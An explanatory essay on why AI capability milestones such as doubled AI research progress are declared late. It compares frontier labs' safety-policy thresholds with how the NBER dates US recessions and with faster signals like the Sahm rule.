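# Real-time and retrospective declaration of AI capability milestones

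## What a capability milestone is and why its date may be known late

An AI capability milestone is a level of ability, or a pace of progress, that someone describes in advance so that people can later judge whether AI has reached it. Examples include a model that can do a junior programmer's job and AI research running at twice its old speed. AI companies write milestones into their safety policies, forecasters make predictions about them, and governments may want to tie rules to them. These uses depend on knowing when AI passed the milestone, which for some milestones nobody can determine with confidence until months afterwards.

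### Event and declaration

The *event date* of a milestone is the month in which AI passed it, as far as later evidence can show. The *declaration date* is the day on which a body with standing to do so declares that AI has passed it. The *declaration lag* is the time between the two.

Suppose an AI company's pace of progress doubles in March. Its next model, in April, is surprisingly good, but one good model could be luck. By August, three models in a row have performed well above the old trend. Outside reviewers spend September examining the company's data, and on 10 October they publish their conclusion that the pace doubled in March. The event date is March, the declaration date is 10 October, and the lag is about seven months. Anything the company trained or released during the lag was subject to the pre-milestone rules.

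The event date here is itself an estimate. Better data might move it to February, and the declaration date would stay where it is. (Economists live with the same arrangement: a committee names the month in which a US recession began, usually long after that month.)

A real example is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set an early warning threshold, and the reviewers thought it plausible that the models it had on 15 July had already crossed it. They published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later, and did not make a stronger claim.

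In principle, the lag can also be negative. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for doubled progress because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. If the doubling arrives only with those later models, the declaration will have preceded the milestone.

### States and rates

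A *state milestone* is one that a single test can show, such as a model completing a stated task. If the milestone is that an AI system proves a certain theorem, one proof that passes a computer check is enough to show that the milestone was reached, even if the system fails on later attempts. The event date may still be uncertain, because a model may have had the ability for weeks before anyone gave it the problem.

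A *rate milestone* concerns the pace of change, such as AI progress running at twice its earlier rate. One test cannot show this, just as one odometer reading cannot give a car's speed. Showing it requires a baseline (the earlier rate of progress and the years it covers), several data points from after the change, and an explanation of the cause. The cause matters because these milestones are usually about AI speeding up research, so a company that doubled its pace by buying far more chips has not reached one.

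A hypothetical example shows why later data points are needed. Suppose the best model's score on some scale used to rise 3 points a quarter, and any one score may be off by 3 points. This quarter the score rises 6 points. The pace could have doubled, or this could be an ordinary quarter plus a measurement error. After a second quarter at the new pace, the score has risen 12 points where the old trend would have given 6, and the same error could explain only half of the surplus. After a third quarter, it could explain only a third. The pace had doubled by the first of these quarters, but it took most of a year to gather this much evidence for it.

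One threshold can contain both sorts of milestone. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company crosses its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Replacing the staff is a state milestone, but it is hard to test for. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or setting research strategy when they wrote *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop. The date of a state milestone can therefore also be known late if nobody has built a test for it.

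### How AI speeds up AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can already do parts of this. Coding agents write and debug the code for experiments, and other tools chart the results and look for patterns across many runs. Early evidence suggests that models can also predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

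Faster research produces a better model sooner, and that model then does more of the next round of research. If this loop sustains itself through improvements in AI software, with no growth in computing hardware, it is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

Whether the loop gets that far depends on bottlenecks. Toner and colleagues describe one possible limit using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a whole system speeds up when only some parts get faster. If AI does 80% of the work of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% alone, the project takes 28% as long, making it about 3.6 times faster. If AI did that 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster. People at the workshop disagreed about whether such limits would hold. Those who expected an explosion thought that faster progress would soon remove the bottlenecks, while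 others thought that AI was automating unusually easy tasks. Either side could explain away most new evidence, which is part of why Toner and colleagues expect an explosion to be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Measures of progress

The *speedup multiple* is the current rate of overall AI progress divided by a baseline rate from before AI contributed much to research. At a multiple of two, one year brings as much progress as two years did at the baseline rate.

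That definition needs a unit of progress, and the usual candidate is *effective compute*. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. For a 2025 pilot survey of forecasters, METR defined the growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's compute, using the algorithms of its time, to match the newer one. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. The weakness of this definition is that it's hard to establish when two models perform equally well. No single benchmark can compare models of very different ability, so METR fell back on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

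Effective compute grows by multiplication, so "double the rate" means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years of progress into one would give an 81-fold gain.

*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers work with AI help. People often confuse it with the speedup multiple, but it is usually much larger, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. In Anthropic's example, overall progress going twice as fast means a factor of 81 in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Algorithms therefore have to improve three times as fast. Labour uplift must be larger still, because researchers need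 compute to test their ideas and AI help does not give them more of it. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, so a threefold speedup requires a ninefold uplift.

By Cotra's own estimate, researchers would have to work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. That figure rises to perhaps 10 after some months at the faster pace, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. On the same assumptions, if researchers work twice as fast, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

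These figures are very uncertain, as Cotra says. Cotra points out that 10 is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff informally report, but this is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at the company in May, it thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing, and the difficulty people have giving calibrated answers to such questions.

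Two more measures track how capable models are. The research group Epoch AI maintains the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, scores about 162 on it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

The *time horizon*, which METR measures, is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of 2026, had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. An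 ECI score and a time horizon each describe one model, so finding a rate of progress requires comparing several models by date.

### Where the delay comes from

Four things delay the declaration of a rate milestone: the wording of the threshold, the wait for data, the statistical difficulty of telling a change from noise, and the time needed to review and publish.

The wording of a threshold can delay its declaration. For example, a threshold that requires a faster pace over a full year can't be declared met until the year is up. Wording can also leave people unsure what to look for. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling either overall progress or the productivity of researchers. On the arithmetic above, doubling researchers' productivity corresponds to a speedup multiple of about 1.2.

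Data arrive slowly because developers release models at intervals and some evidence appears only after the change it measures. Economists distinguish *leading indicators*, which move before an event, from *lagging indicators*, which confirm it afterwards. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as leading indicators, since models have an ability before anyone makes much use of it. Information about how AI companies use AI comes later, and the companies may not want to share it. Hiring figures could be especially slow to change, because AI might reduce researchers' role well before a company changes whom it employs.

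Noisy measurements also make it hard to see a small *break*, the statistical term for a point where a trend changes slope or jumps to a new level. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than five months' progress at the recent pace. Time horizons can be much noisier. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates can also vary with the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

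Review takes weeks or months even when the data are in hand. The METR team spent 11 weeks on that estimate. The best evidence may also stay secret when the results are published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders must wait for other data to check the conclusion.

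These delays partly overlap. Reviewers can start work before the last model comes out, and a company can settle its wording years ahead. But nobody can test for a break until the necessary data exist.

### Why the date matters

Companies and governments can attach consequences to a milestone, and the consequences start when somebody declares it. At Anthropic, a risk report that covers models past the threshold must go to an outside reviewer if the public version has significant redactions. The company has also said that if it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. Governments may have to decide what AI companies must report, or how much human involvement in AI research to require. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already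 take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up just because AI does.

The declaration may therefore come too late. If the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month lag covers what used to be a year of progress, and the safeguards meant for that year would be missing. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. The absence of a declaration offers little reassurance either. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

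The opposite worry is that somebody will declare a milestone that AI has not passed. A few strong models in a row may reflect chance or a large purchase of chips. A company that paused on such evidence would needlessly lose ground to its competitors, and people might take the next warning less seriously. A false alarm could also lead to hurried, bad rules, such as the overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI development that Chan and colleagues mention as a possible result of rapid progress.

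Waiting for more data makes a wrong declaration less likely but a late one more likely. A *provisional call* is an early statement, open to withdrawal, that AI has probably passed a milestone. It has the opposite effect. How long to wait depends on which mistake would do more harm, and people who disagree about how fast AI research can accelerate will also disagree about which mistake is worse.

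## How recessions are dated and what fills the gap until the call

The Business Cycle Dating Committee, a panel of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), sets the official dates of US recessions. The NBER is a private nonprofit, but the US government recognises its chronology and publishes none of its own. The committee has recorded the month of every turning point since 1980 and the day it announced each one. Economics therefore has more than forty years of data on declaration lags, which AI milestones lack.

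### What the committee looks for

The committee names two months for every recession. The *peak* is the month in which a range of economic measures reach their highest level before a significant decline. The *trough* is the month in which activity stops falling and begins a sustained rise. The recession runs from the month after the peak through the trough month, so a peak in March and a trough in September make a six-month recession.

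A recession in this sense is a period in which the economy shrinks, and it can end while the economy is still very weak. The trough after the 2008 financial crisis came in June 2009, but the number of jobs did not return to its earlier peak until May 2014. The start of a recession is a rate milestone because it depends on whether the economy is growing or shrinking.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a set of questions and answers last revised in October 2025, lists six monthly series that the committee consults:

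- payroll employment, from a large survey of employers
- employment according to a separate survey of households
- real personal income less transfers, meaning income adjusted for inflation and without government benefits
- real consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for inflation
- industrial production

The committee also looks at two quarterly measures of total economic output, gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income (GDI). In principle these are equal, because every sale is income to somebody, but statisticians estimate them from different data and the estimates often differ. The committee has no fixed formula for how much weight to give each series.

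To count as a recession, a downturn must be significant (depth), spread across the economy (diffusion) and last more than a few months (duration). None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. A downturn must meet each one to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

Choosing the exact month takes further judgement. If activity is roughly flat around a turning point, the committee picks the end of the flat stretch. It also discounts disruptions from outside the normal workings of the economy, such as strikes. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003) dated the end of the 2001 recession to November. Sales and monthly GDP had been lowest in September, but the committee attributed part of that to the attacks of 11 September and noted that jobs, income and industrial production were lower in October and November than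 in September.

The committee waits partly because statisticians revise their early figures, sometimes by enough to turn a rise into a fall, and partly because a downturn may prove too small to count. In NBER's memo of 7 January 2008, the committee explained that before naming a peak it waits until activity has fallen far enough to pass the depth test even if recovery began immediately. It also doesn't use forecasts. It therefore names a peak only when hardly anything that could happen next would change the answer, which is a much stricter standard than thinking a recession likely.

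### Every call since 1980

NBER lists twelve formal calls, two for each of six recessions:

| Turning point | Month | Announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 |
| Trough | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| Peak | July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 |
| Trough | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| Peak | July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 |
| Trough | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
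| Peak | March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 |
| Trough | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| Peak | December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 |
| Trough | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| Peak | February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 |
| Trough | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

The committee announces peaks about 7 months after they occur, on average, and troughs about 15 months after. Recessions are often short, so the lag can be longer than the recession. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and the 2001 recession ended in the same month that its start was announced. On 8 July 1981, the committee declared that an expansion had begun a year earlier. It later dated the peak of that expansion to July 1981.

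### The year-long wait of 2008

The January 2008 memo came out one month after the peak the committee would later declare. The latest turning point it listed was still the November 2001 trough.

The evidence over the following months was mixed. Payroll employment fell every month, but GDP, by the estimates then available, dipped at the end of 2007, rose in the first two quarters of 2008 and did not fall again until the third. Real income fluctuated just below its December level until June. After many of the monthly measures declined sharply, the committee met by conference call on 28 November and published its decision on 1 December.

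The table below lists each measure's peak, as given in NBER's announcement of 1 December 2008, and its trough, from the announcement of 20 September 2010 that dated the end of the same recession.

| Measure | Peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | December 2007 | December 2009 |
| Household-survey employment | November 2007 | December 2009 |
| Real income less transfers | December 2007 | October 2009 |
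| Industrial production | January 2008 | June 2009 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 | June 2009 |
| GDP | second quarter of 2008 | second quarter of 2009 |
| GDI | third quarter of 2007 | second and third quarters of 2009, almost equal |
| **Committee's date** | **December 2007** | **June 2009** |

No mechanical rule would obviously pick December 2007 from the middle column. Frankel (2008), a member of the committee, explained the choice in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*. Frankel offered a simple-minded way to get the right answer, which was to average the peak dates of the two output measures. That gives midnight on New Year's Eve 2007. But Frankel thought it was more accurate to say that output had been on a rough plateau from the autumn of 2007 to the summer of 2008. Employment had a clear peak, so the committee gave it the most weight.

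Payrolls had pointed to December all along, so choosing the month probably accounts for little of the delay. Finding out whether the downturn was deep enough to be a recession took most of the year. Until the autumn, one could still reasonably read the data as showing a slump too mild to qualify.

### Four months in 2020

The pandemic recession produced the fastest call on record. Employment, income and consumer spending all peaked by February 2020 and then collapsed.

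Even so, some of the usual measures worked badly. Both employment surveys cover a period that includes the 12th of the month, so the March surveys missed the wave of layoffs in the second half of March. The employer survey also counted workers on paid furlough as employed. The committee normally gives little weight to new claims for unemployment insurance, because the monthly surveys are more reliable, but this time it used the claims to make up for what the surveys missed.

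The more serious problem was duration, because a recession is supposed to last more than a few months and nobody knew on 8 June 2020 how long this one would last. In its announcement that day, NBER's committee concluded that the fall in jobs and production was so large and widespread that the episode would count as a recession even if it proved brief. It lasted two months, the shortest US recession on record, and had ended before the announcement.

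Waiting for two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, the popular definition of a recession, would have taken longer. Frankel pointed out in The Guardian's *The US Is Officially in Recession Thanks to The Corona Virus Crisis* (2020) that the first official estimate for the second quarter was not due until 30 July. The committee still lagged behind most people, who by June had known for weeks that the economy was in recession. It spent those weeks making sure of the month the recession began.

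### Why troughs take longer

In Belfer Center's *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim End of Recession* (2010), Frankel gave three reasons why NBER's committee is slow to call troughs: the indicators disagree about the month, statisticians revise the data, and a new downturn might turn out to belong to the old recession. The first two also apply to peaks. The 2020 trough suggests that the third explains most of the delay. The committee waited 15 months, until 19 July 2021, to announce that the trough was in April 2020, even though it reported that all the indicators pointed clearly to that month.

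If the economy shrinks again soon after an apparent trough, the committee has to decide whether this is a second recession or a continuation of the first. If it is a continuation, the apparent trough was not the real one, and any announcement of it was wrong. So the committee waits to announce a trough until the recovery has been long and strong enough for any new downturn to count as a separate recession. Announcing a peak doesn't carry this risk, because once output has fallen far enough, there has been a recession whatever happens next.

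The risk was real in 1980 and 1981, when the economy fell, recovered for a year and fell again. The committee treated the two declines as separate recessions, partly because the main indicators had rebounded so well in between. If the rebound had been weaker, the committee might have counted a single recession and left July 1980 out of the table.

The committee's members argued about the same risk in public in 2010. According to NBER's announcement of 12 April 2010, they met in person on 8 April and decided that naming a trough would be premature, although most indicators had been rising for months. One member, Robert Gordon, posted a dissent. Frankel (2010) thought the recession was probably over, and had written so a week earlier, but was comfortable with waiting. Frankel saw a more than 1% chance that the economy could start falling sharply the next day, in which case the committee might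 have to retract its announcement. Brookings' *Who Decides When The Recession Ends?* (2010), by a labour economist outside the committee, made a similar case, arguing that employers who believed in the recovery would be hiring, but payrolls had grown noticeably in only one of the previous four months.

Delaying over a 1% risk is very cautious. Most people making decisions in April 2010 would have correctly treated the recession as over. The committee waited for the summer's revisions to GDP and GDI, and in September it named June 2009 as the month the recession ended.

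Employment makes a trough harder to date because it often recovers last. After the trough of November 2001, payrolls kept falling for 21 months. By mid-2003 the unemployment rate had risen from 5.6% to 6.4%, and the committee had to explain how the economy could be in an expansion. It answered that higher productivity was increasing output even with fewer workers. It cited employment as the main reason the trough had been so hard to date.

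### Complaints about the committee

When the committee declined in April 2010 to name a trough, Kaiser observed in the Reuters report *Revisions, divisions slow NBER's recession call* that its decisions usually come so late that investors ignore them. Frankel accepted the description and defended the practice: "We deliberately get there last." Forecasters and newsletters already compete to be first, and people who rely on the official dates, from researchers to speechwriters, would be confused if the dates kept changing.

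A second complaint is that nobody can reproduce the decisions, because a committee of unelected professors weighs the series differently each time, whereas anyone can check whether GDP fell for two quarters running. The complaint has some merit. In its January 2008 memo the committee called real GDP the single best measure of activity. Eleven months later GDP did not clearly identify the peak, so the committee used employment to date it. In 2010 it relied on output instead, choosing June 2009 as the trough because output had turned up by then, although employment did not reach its low until December. The committee has also changed its standard for declaring a trough. In 2003 it thought it important to wait until GDP was well above its pre-recession peak, but in 2010 it declared the trough with output still 1.3% below the previous peak.

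The committee replies that a fixed rule would do worse. The 2001 recession did not contain two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, so the two-quarter rule would have missed it. In 2008 the rule would have been even slower than the committee because, according to the Guardian article, the necessary GDP revision came a year and a half after the committee's announcement. The rule can also indicate recessions that never happened. Early figures showed a recession in Britain in 2011–12, and politicians and researchers discussed it as fact until revised data erased it in June 2013. In the US, early figures showed two quarters of decline in 2022. The committee did not declare a recession, and Frankel noted in September 2024 that revised data had confirmed there was none that year.

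These cases are good evidence against a rule based on GDP alone, but they don't show that the committee needs so much discretion, since a better rule might use the monthly series the committee uses.

The third complaint is that the committee has never changed a date it announced. This may be because it waits long enough to be right, or because it is reluctant to admit mistakes. March 2001 looks the most doubtful of its dates. In NBER's memo of 21 October 2003, the committee reported that GDP had peaked in the fourth quarter of 2000 and payrolls in February 2001. Gongloff (2004), in *Did recession begin in 2000?*, reported that the committee was considering an earlier peak, possibly November 2000. This mattered politically because President Bush was seeking re-election, and a date before he took office in January 2001 would have put the start of the recession under President Clinton. An NBER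 spokeswoman denied any political motive and attributed the review to a new monthly estimate of GDP, and the committee kept the March date.

The committee says it would change a date if it concluded that the date was wrong. But frequent changes would weaken its claim to be definitive, as Frankel acknowledged, so it has a reason to leave a borderline date alone. A record of never revising dates therefore reflects both accuracy and that incentive, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed.

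### The Sahm rule

People who need to know sooner use other signals. The best known is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm devised in 2019, when she was at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It uses one series, the unemployment rate:

*Sahm reading = latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months*

A reading of 0.50 percentage points or more signals that a recession has begun. Averaging over three months smooths out noise. The rule works, to the extent that it does, because US unemployment has usually kept rising once it was up by half a point.

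Sahm designed the rule to trigger stimulus payments, not to settle the dates of recessions. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she proposed that the government automatically send money to every household when the reading reached 0.50. The first round would cost 0.7% of GDP, with more in later years if unemployment rose by a total of at least 2 points. She wanted the payments to be automatic so that they would arrive quickly. In 2008 the tax authority needed about 60 days to program its systems once Congress had settled the details, and it couldn't send payments during the tax filing season. Households got the money between May and July.

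The Sahm rule has a good record on speed. *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that it had signalled by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It also signalled too early in 1959 and 1969, before recessions that did come, and gave a false alarm in November 1976. Nine recessions are a small sample, and Sahm chose the threshold after most of them had happened. The report also stresses that there is no theoretical reason the pattern must continue.

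The Sahm rule signalled a recession again on 2 August 2024. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the reading was 0.53 percentage points. Share prices fell heavily that day. Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm did not think the economy was in recession.

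She explained that the unemployment rate can rise because employers are laying people off or because more people have started looking for work. A few days before the signal, Fortune (2024) had reported her view that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were adding to the number of job-seekers, so the rule was probably overstating the economy's weakness. The data partly supported this view. Around a third of the past year's increase in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the workforce, and almost two-thirds came from people who had lost jobs. But the layoff rate was still low, payrolls were growing, and GDP had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter.

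No recession followed the signal, as Fortune (2025) confirmed in December 2025. By then the reading had climbed back to 0.43, and some economists expected another signal. *US recession gauges show no signals on Nov. 30* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the reading was zero by 30 November 2026, with unemployment at 4.1%. The NBER has named no peak after February 2020. It has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak, so after more than two years it is very unlikely to date one to mid-2024.

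The false alarm triggered no payments because Congress had never adopted the automatic system, as Reason noted at the time. Under Sahm's plan, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion in a growing economy, on a signal that Sahm herself didn't believe. She had suggested a possible safeguard in 2019, in which Congress would settle the size and delivery of the payments in advance, then vote once the trigger was met. That would keep most of the speed and let Congress look at the evidence before the money went out.

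### A statistical model in real time

The Sahm rule leaves out most of the data the committee reads, and a *Markov-switching model* uses more of it. The model treats the economy as being in one of two states, expansion or recession, each with its own typical growth rate and a small chance each month of switching to the other. Nobody observes the state directly, so the model starts from last month's probability of recession and updates it using the new figures.

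A mild recession can take half a year to recognise, while a collapse like that of 2020 is obvious almost at once, because worse figures raise the probability of recession faster. Suppose, in a simplified calculation, that the odds of recession start at 1 to 49, each month's figures are three times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, and the economy doesn't switch again. After three such months the odds are 27 to 49, a probability of 36%. After five months they are 243 to 49, or 83%. If each month's figures are instead twenty times as likely in a recession, the probability reaches 89% after two months.

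Chauvet and Piger (2008), in *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods*, tested how such a model would have performed against the NBER. They used four of the committee's monthly series: payroll employment, industrial production, real sales and real income less transfers. They rebuilt the data as they stood in each month, before later revisions. A model tested on revised data has information that nobody had at the time, so it looks faster and more accurate than it could have been.

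Over about thirty years of this real-time data, the Markov-switching model identified the NBER's turning points accurately and raised no false alarms. A simpler algorithm that looks for highs and lows in the series also found them all. Both would have identified troughs significantly faster than the committee, especially the Markov-switching model. The committee was already fairly quick to identify peaks.

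For troughs at least, the data were usually enough to identify the turning point well before the committee announced it. Much of the lag came from the committee waiting until it was almost certain. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because the model's calls require only a high probability and can be freely revised, whereas the committee wants never to retract one. The test also covered only a handful of recessions, whose dates the researchers already knew when they designed it. The Sahm rule also had a good record over past recessions, but it gave an apparently false signal in 2024.

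### Who has to wait for the call

Although the faster signals are imperfect, the delay in the official call does little harm, because nobody has to wait for it. US law does not define a recession, and Congress and the Federal Reserve can act on whatever evidence they have. Congress enacted tax rebates on 13 February 2008, more than nine months before the committee announced the recession that the rebates were meant to soften. Congress passed its largest pandemic relief package in March 2020, and the committee announced that year's recession in June.

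Central banks don't need to believe that a recession has begun before they act. Employ America, a policy group, argued in 2024 that the Fed's job is to manage risk. People usually design recession rules to avoid false alarms, so there is some danger of recession even when a rule hasn't been triggered, and a central bank that waited for the trigger would have given up on preventing one.

Most people who use the official dates are researchers comparing past recessions, and they can wait. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008), published two weeks after the December 2008 call, likewise distinguished economists, who need an agreed chronology but lose little if it takes time, from policymakers, who might find the recession already over if they waited for an official declaration.

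Some people who use AI milestones can wait a year for a reliable date, such as a researcher studying when AI began to speed up its own development or a forecaster checking whether a prediction came true. For them, the NBER's procedure would be a good model.

A threshold that triggers duties is different, because the date also determines when those duties begin. For example, Anthropic's policy can require an outside review, but that obligation starts only when the company determines that the threshold has been crossed. Until then, outsiders who believe it has been crossed can argue for a review but can't start one.

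The closest economic comparison is Sahm's proposal for automatic payments. If Congress had adopted it with the NBER's announcement as the trigger, the first money in the 2007–09 recession would have gone out after December 2008, at least five months later than the actual rebates. In 1991 and 2020, it would have gone out after the recession had ended. The committee's usual lags would have become a serious problem once payments depended on them. Sahm avoided this by choosing a quick, public signal, and accepted some false alarms in exchange.

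An AI company is free to act early, just as Congress was in 2008, but this helps only if the company wants to act. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026, which relied partly on what it expected of future models, came sooner than the strictest reading of the evidence required. But politicians in a recession usually want to be seen sending help, while the duties attached to an AI threshold can be costly to the company that declares it. The company may then find a late declaration convenient, and it will always have good reasons for caution. One early declaration by one company is not much evidence of what others would do, or of what the same company would do under more commercial pressure.

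Outsiders would also find it harder to fill the gap. The US government publishes the unemployment rate every month, and anyone can easily compute the Sahm reading from it. If the NBER committee took five years to make its next call, the public would still know roughly how the economy was doing. But much of the best evidence about the pace of progress in AI research stays inside the companies, as the redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed.

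## How speedup thresholds are worded and when the evidence for them arrives

How soon a company can declare a speedup milestone depends on what its threshold requires. Some thresholds can be met with a forecast, while others require months of faster progress first. Most early evidence is about how fast researchers work, and converting that into a rate of AI progress requires disputed assumptions.

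### How Anthropic's test changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, put the threshold at the point where the company determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In principle, a company could cross this threshold before progress sped up, because the wording concerns what a model could do. But it's hard to see how anyone would test for that without using the model and watching the pace of progress double.

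Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with a test of the pace of progress. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if it could "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities progressing at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation was a plausible cause. The same version added the alternative test of replacing the whole research staff, and defined competitive cost as within a factor of five.

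Nobody can observe the April baseline. Suppose AI capabilities rise 10 points a year on some index, the same rate as before AI helped with research, but the company believes that good ideas have become scarcer and that the pace would have fallen to 4 points without AI. Under the April wording, AI has more than doubled the pace and the company has crossed the threshold, even though the index is rising no faster than before.

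Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, excludes this case. The pace must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate that Anthropic observed over an extended period before AI contributed significantly. In the example, that means 20 points a year. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the trend may continue if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, but the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI at an increasing pace). Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

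Since July, Anthropic has also required that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In April, it was enough that it "could" do so.

Both July changes make the threshold harder to meet. If AI triples the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the resulting pace is only 1.5 times the historical one, the company has passed the April version but not the July one. The changes came a week before the date on which, in METR's later view, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave a good reason for them, but a company that edits a threshold while approaching it also changes the date on which it counts as crossed.

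### Which clauses allow a prompt declaration

The word "expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met without waiting for data. But the company doesn't have to declare early. The policy doesn't specify how soon the doubling must come or how confident the company must be, so a company that would rather not declare can forecast its own progress more cautiously.

Evidence for a threshold worded with "observe" takes longer to arrive, though perhaps less long than it first appears. A footnote defines extended progress as lasting "over at least three model generations", but this applies only to the baseline, so that a single outlier model from years ago can't raise it. The policy sets no minimum duration for the new, faster pace. In practice Anthropic has been stricter than its text. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, quotes the company's April 2026 document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in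 which the company judged the acceleration to be well short of a "sustained" doubling.

The attribution clause requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so AI doesn't have to double the pace alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's October assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. If more chips and staff brought the total speedup to two times, the clause could still be satisfied.

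All of this depends on Anthropic making a determination, and the policy sets deadlines only for the steps after that. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also asks outside reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report.

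### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its highest threshold for self-improvement at fully automated AI research and gave two indicators, either of which was enough to meet it. The leading indicator was a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator was a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Pairing a state milestone with a rate milestone is sensible, because the rate can reveal a change that tests of the agent missed. But the lagging indicator required five times the 2024 pace, far more than Anthropic's doubling, and nobody could confirm it until that pace had lasted for months.

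The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also had two levels for AI research. A model reached the acceleration level if developers had used it to speed up AI development and progress had become substantially faster than historical rates. The framework gave no number for "substantially". A model reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Google DeepMind planned to compensate for late recognition with early-warning tests, with alert levels set low enough to go off before a model reached the real threshold.

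| Clause | Can a company tell in real time? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: expects a doubled pace | Yes, or even beforehand |
| Anthropic: observes a doubled pace | No, because several models must come out first |
| Anthropic: double the fastest extended past rate | The past rate is on record, but the new one takes time to measure |
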